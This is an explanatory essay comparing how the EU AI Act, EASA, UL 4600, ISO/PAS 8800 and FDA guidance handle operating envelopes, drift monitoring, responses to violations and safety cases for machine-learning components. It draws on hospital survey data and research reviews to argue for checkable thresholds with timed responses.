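The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. The duties will not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to sector rules that must take its main requirements into account.

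### The envelope

EASA's requirement to specify ranges, distributions and dependencies is the most exact. The joint aviation standard will probably be similar, because Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's two chairs, co-wrote the 2023 paper on describing envelopes for aeronautical products. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 also call for developers to define the conditions of use.

A medical device has an intended use instead, such as estimating the risk of sepsis in adult inpatients. That use excludes children but doesn't fix the mix of adult patients, so a hospital could stay within it even if its mix changed as sharply as in the first COVID-19 wave.

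The AI Act is only slightly more specific. Article 10 requires the data to reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, and Annex IV requires a description of the system's intended purpose. Neither requires numerical limits, so a description such as "adult patients in Bavarian hospitals" might be enough.

### Checks in operation

EASA wants the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the envelope in range and distribution. The developer therefore needs a per-input monitor and a drift test. Other objectives cover monitoring the component's outputs and its confidence in them, and the system has to record all the results.

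Before the system enters service, the developer should also define the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. The data must be good enough for engineers to find the cause of a problem and start corrective action. These requirements cover four of the five parts of a checked claim: the quantity, threshold, time window and response. EASA doesn't ask for the fifth, a named person, but it divides the work between organisations. The airline monitors whether people use the system safely, while the manufacturer looks for departures from expected behaviour, including drift from the conditions it assumed.

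For aircraft, EASA suggests treating these checks like certification maintenance requirements, which are periodic checks that the safety assessment relies on. For example, a mechanic might download the runway detector's image statistics every 500 flight hours, and the airline would keep the detector switched off until an engineer had compared the statistics with the limits.

The records should show what each deviation was, when it happened and how severe it was. They should also contain the system's inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Nobody knows when a deviation will begin, so the system has to store recent images continuously. At 15 frames a second, the last 30 seconds amount to 450 images. For accident investigations, an aircraft also needs a memory unit that survives a crash.

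Article 72 of the AI Act is much less specific. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, to check that it still complies with the Act. It doesn't mention input distributions, thresholds or detection delays. A provider might satisfy it with yearly accuracy figures from customers, although the US veterans' risk score shows how late such figures can reveal a change. The Act originally called for a common template for the plan, but the European Commission proposed removing it, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

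NPA 2025-07 responds to the part of the Act that contains the documentation duty. That part doesn't include Article 72, but the omission matters less in aviation, where binding rules already require manufacturers to collect and analyse failure reports.

The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives, which the National Health Council, a US patient organisation, describes as covering software changes, performance in real use and continuous risk assessment. Later that year, the agency asked for advice on how to measure performance in use. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* describes one suggestion, from a paper by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, to build mandatory feedback forms into the software. Such forms could have collected the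 Michigan nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts, but they would miss any mistakes that users don't notice.

With its safety performance indicators, UL 4600 has stricter requirements for monitoring than the AI Act or the medical guidance.

### The response to a violation

According to EASA, if an input is outside the learned component's envelope but inside the aircraft's, another function has to deliver the intended result. If the input is outside the aircraft's envelope, no function can deliver that result, and alerts and procedures have to keep the aircraft safe.

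ASTM F3269-21, a voluntary aviation standard, describes one way to build such a response. A monitor checks the outputs of a component that engineers can't fully assure in advance, and switches to a recovery function if the outputs cross a fixed limit. Torens and colleagues found little published work that uses this design to check inputs. They cite one experiment in which a network used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. A monitor checked for signs that dirt, blur or the time of day had degraded the network's performance, and switched to a different network or a conventional controller if it found them.

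Aviation has a binding procedure for problems that affect a whole fleet, and it predates machine learning. The manufacturer must investigate and report any condition that could be unsafe. If the authority finds the condition unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, which tells operators what to do and by when. A drift alert can start this procedure, but the manufacturer must first judge whether the drift could be unsafe. It can do this much faster if its safety case already states how the error rate depends on the input that has changed.

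The FDA's guidance on planned changes, final since December 2024, applies when a manufacturer responds to drift by retraining the model. The manufacturer writes a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, their risks, and how it will collect data, retrain and test. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on each year's patients if the new version finds at least 80% of the cases in a test set and raises no more false alerts than the old one. Hospitals would then receive the new version without waiting for another authorisation. The plan can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, such as adapting the model to a new disease.

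Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The duty is strong, but the condition that triggers it is vague, so a provider without a threshold can keep postponing the conclusion that something is wrong.

### Arguments and records

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require an argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. EASA's concept paper lists objectives with ways to meet them and ties the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, but doesn't require a separate safety case. EU law is stricter about air traffic services. A provider that changes its systems must supply a "complete, documented and valid argument" that it will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them, and must specify how it will monitor whether it does. These duties already apply to changes that introduce a learned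 component.

Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what it must contain, including a description of the data, test results, known limits on performance and the monitoring plan. The provider must explain why its performance metrics are suitable but does not have to connect these items in a single argument.

The sign recogniser shows why this matters, although the Act wouldn't apply to it directly. Its file could accurately report a test error rate of 1.95%, note that 5% of the test images show night scenes, and include a plan to review accuracy every year. Nobody would be required to record that the recogniser exceeds its 2% error limit when the share of night scenes rises above 5.3%.

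The table leaves out NPA 2025-07 and ARP6983/ED-324, whose wording may still change.

| Text | Binding in December 2026? | Envelope | Check in operation | Response | Argument required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper (2024) | No, unless EASA applies it to a project | Ranges, distributions and dependencies | Inputs, outputs and confidence | Another function or a safe procedure, then corrective action | No, but results feed a safety assessment |
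| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Conditions of use and inputs | Monitoring in operation | Reassess safety | Yes |
| UL 4600 | No | Operational design domain | Indicators with thresholds | Keep the vehicle safe and repair the argument | Yes |
| FDA guidance | No, but an authorised change plan has legal force | Intended use | Monitoring recommended | Changes agreed in advance | Only about the effects of planned changes |
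| EU AI Act | Yes, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Intended purpose and setting | Data on performance | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | No, only documentation |

### What reviews of research report

These requirements don't reveal what developers do. Published research gives some indication, but mainly of what researchers propose.

Hodge and colleagues reviewed out-of-distribution detection methods for every stage of development. They call it the first comprehensive review of the subject for safety assurance. They expect developers to plan before release how to respond to an alert, including what the system does immediately, how people assess the alert and how they correct the cause. They also want the system to log every violation that would invalidate the safety case. This is close to what EASA asks for, but a survey of methods can't show how many developers use them.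 They also quote the view that current safety practices and standards don't adequately address autonomous systems.

Lee and colleagues examined how published safety cases for AI are built. They found no standard vocabulary, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. The cases also tend to address one problem at a time, such as model updates or misuse. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases, where auditors could compare systems and trace changes between versions. Without a registry, outsiders see only the cases that companies and researchers choose to publish, which are probably better than average.

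In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) review 44 studies of how developers monitor and audit AI systems in use. They selected 29 from the 2,131 unique records they found in six databases, added 11 by following citations, and added four by checking the programmes of ten conferences, workshops and tracks held in 2026.

Many of the 44 studies propose a design or prototype, but fewer test one in realistic production, over a long period or as part of an organisation's decision-making. The methods typically detect a problem, document it or control a release. They rarely connect a signal from the running system to the model's history, a responsible person and evidence of compliance. This research supports the AMLAS claim that monitoring will identify unsafe behaviour (G6.8) more than the claim that the system can respond (G6.9).

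Another team might have selected different studies. When the reviewers judged the full texts of 455 papers, their initial agreement was only 0.28 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each reviewer had accepted 30 papers, they would have had only about ten in common. They resolved their disagreements by discussion. They also accepted only studies that described a practical mechanism or process, so the review can't show how many developers have no such mechanism or process.

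### What hospitals and engineers report

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those users said they had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, while 44% said they had done so for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals (65% × 39%) therefore used models without reporting a local check of accuracy. Hospitals that developed their own models or had high operating margins were more likely to report one.

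The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a local evaluation does not have to be continuous. A hospital could have tested its sepsis model carefully in 2019 and still have had no warning of the rise in alerts in spring 2020. The share of hospitals that monitor their inputs may be well below 61%.

Organisations that publish their records, such as the Mayo Clinic, provide firmer evidence of monitoring. But the Mayo Clinic is a large institution that builds its own algorithms, and the survey suggests that such hospitals check their models more than others do.

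Engineers may also ignore the alerts they receive. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. They described alert fatigue, and one said that people typically ignore most alerts because about 90% need no immediate action. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common this is, particularly in safety-critical work.

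Ignoring alerts can be reasonable when most of them are false. In the earlier example of a camera monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, only about 5% of alerts were correct. EASA's objectives for monitoring inputs and outputs don't mention false alarms, so a monitor could meet them and still raise so many that staff learn to ignore it. If the assurance case relies on people responding to alerts, it needs evidence that they do so in time. The developer could collect this by raising test alerts without warning and recording how long staff take to act.

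### Paperwork and checkable thresholds

Critics object that duties like these produce documents instead of safety. The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paper exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and left many hazards unresolved.

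Developers are more likely to give untestable answers when questions are vague. For example, EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask developers how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment. A developer could answer that it "monitors drift continuously and takes appropriate action", which no auditor could show to be false.

The manufacturer of the sign recogniser could instead commit to switching it off at night within seven days if more than 5.3% of the signs in any window of 62,000 appear at night. An auditor can recalculate the share for each window from the log and compare the date of each alert with the date of the response. If the company has many alerts of different kinds, the auditor can check a random sample. If the staff had ignored one alert in ten, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one ignored alert.

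SMIRK's developers fully documented the safety case for their simulated emergency brake, but they still wrongly concluded that the system met a requirement on missed pedestrians. Readers could find the mistake because the documents stated both the limit and the result.

Software can carry out part of an audit. Nirujan and colleagues describe "compliance as code", in which developers turn requirements into rules that a program checks before each release. If a new model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin, the program can block it. This makes it harder to approve a model without looking at the results, but the program will enforce a threshold even if it is useless.

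A manufacturer that set its limit on night signs at 60% would hardly ever cross it, and would pass any audit of how it responded when it did. The auditor therefore also has to check that the threshold follows from the performance claim, which requires an argument as well as records. An auditor reviewing the documents required by the AI Act could confirm that a provider has a monitoring plan and follows it, without establishing that the plan would detect a dangerous change. Regulators would probably gain more by requiring a justified threshold and a timed response for the few most important assumptions than by requiring more documents.
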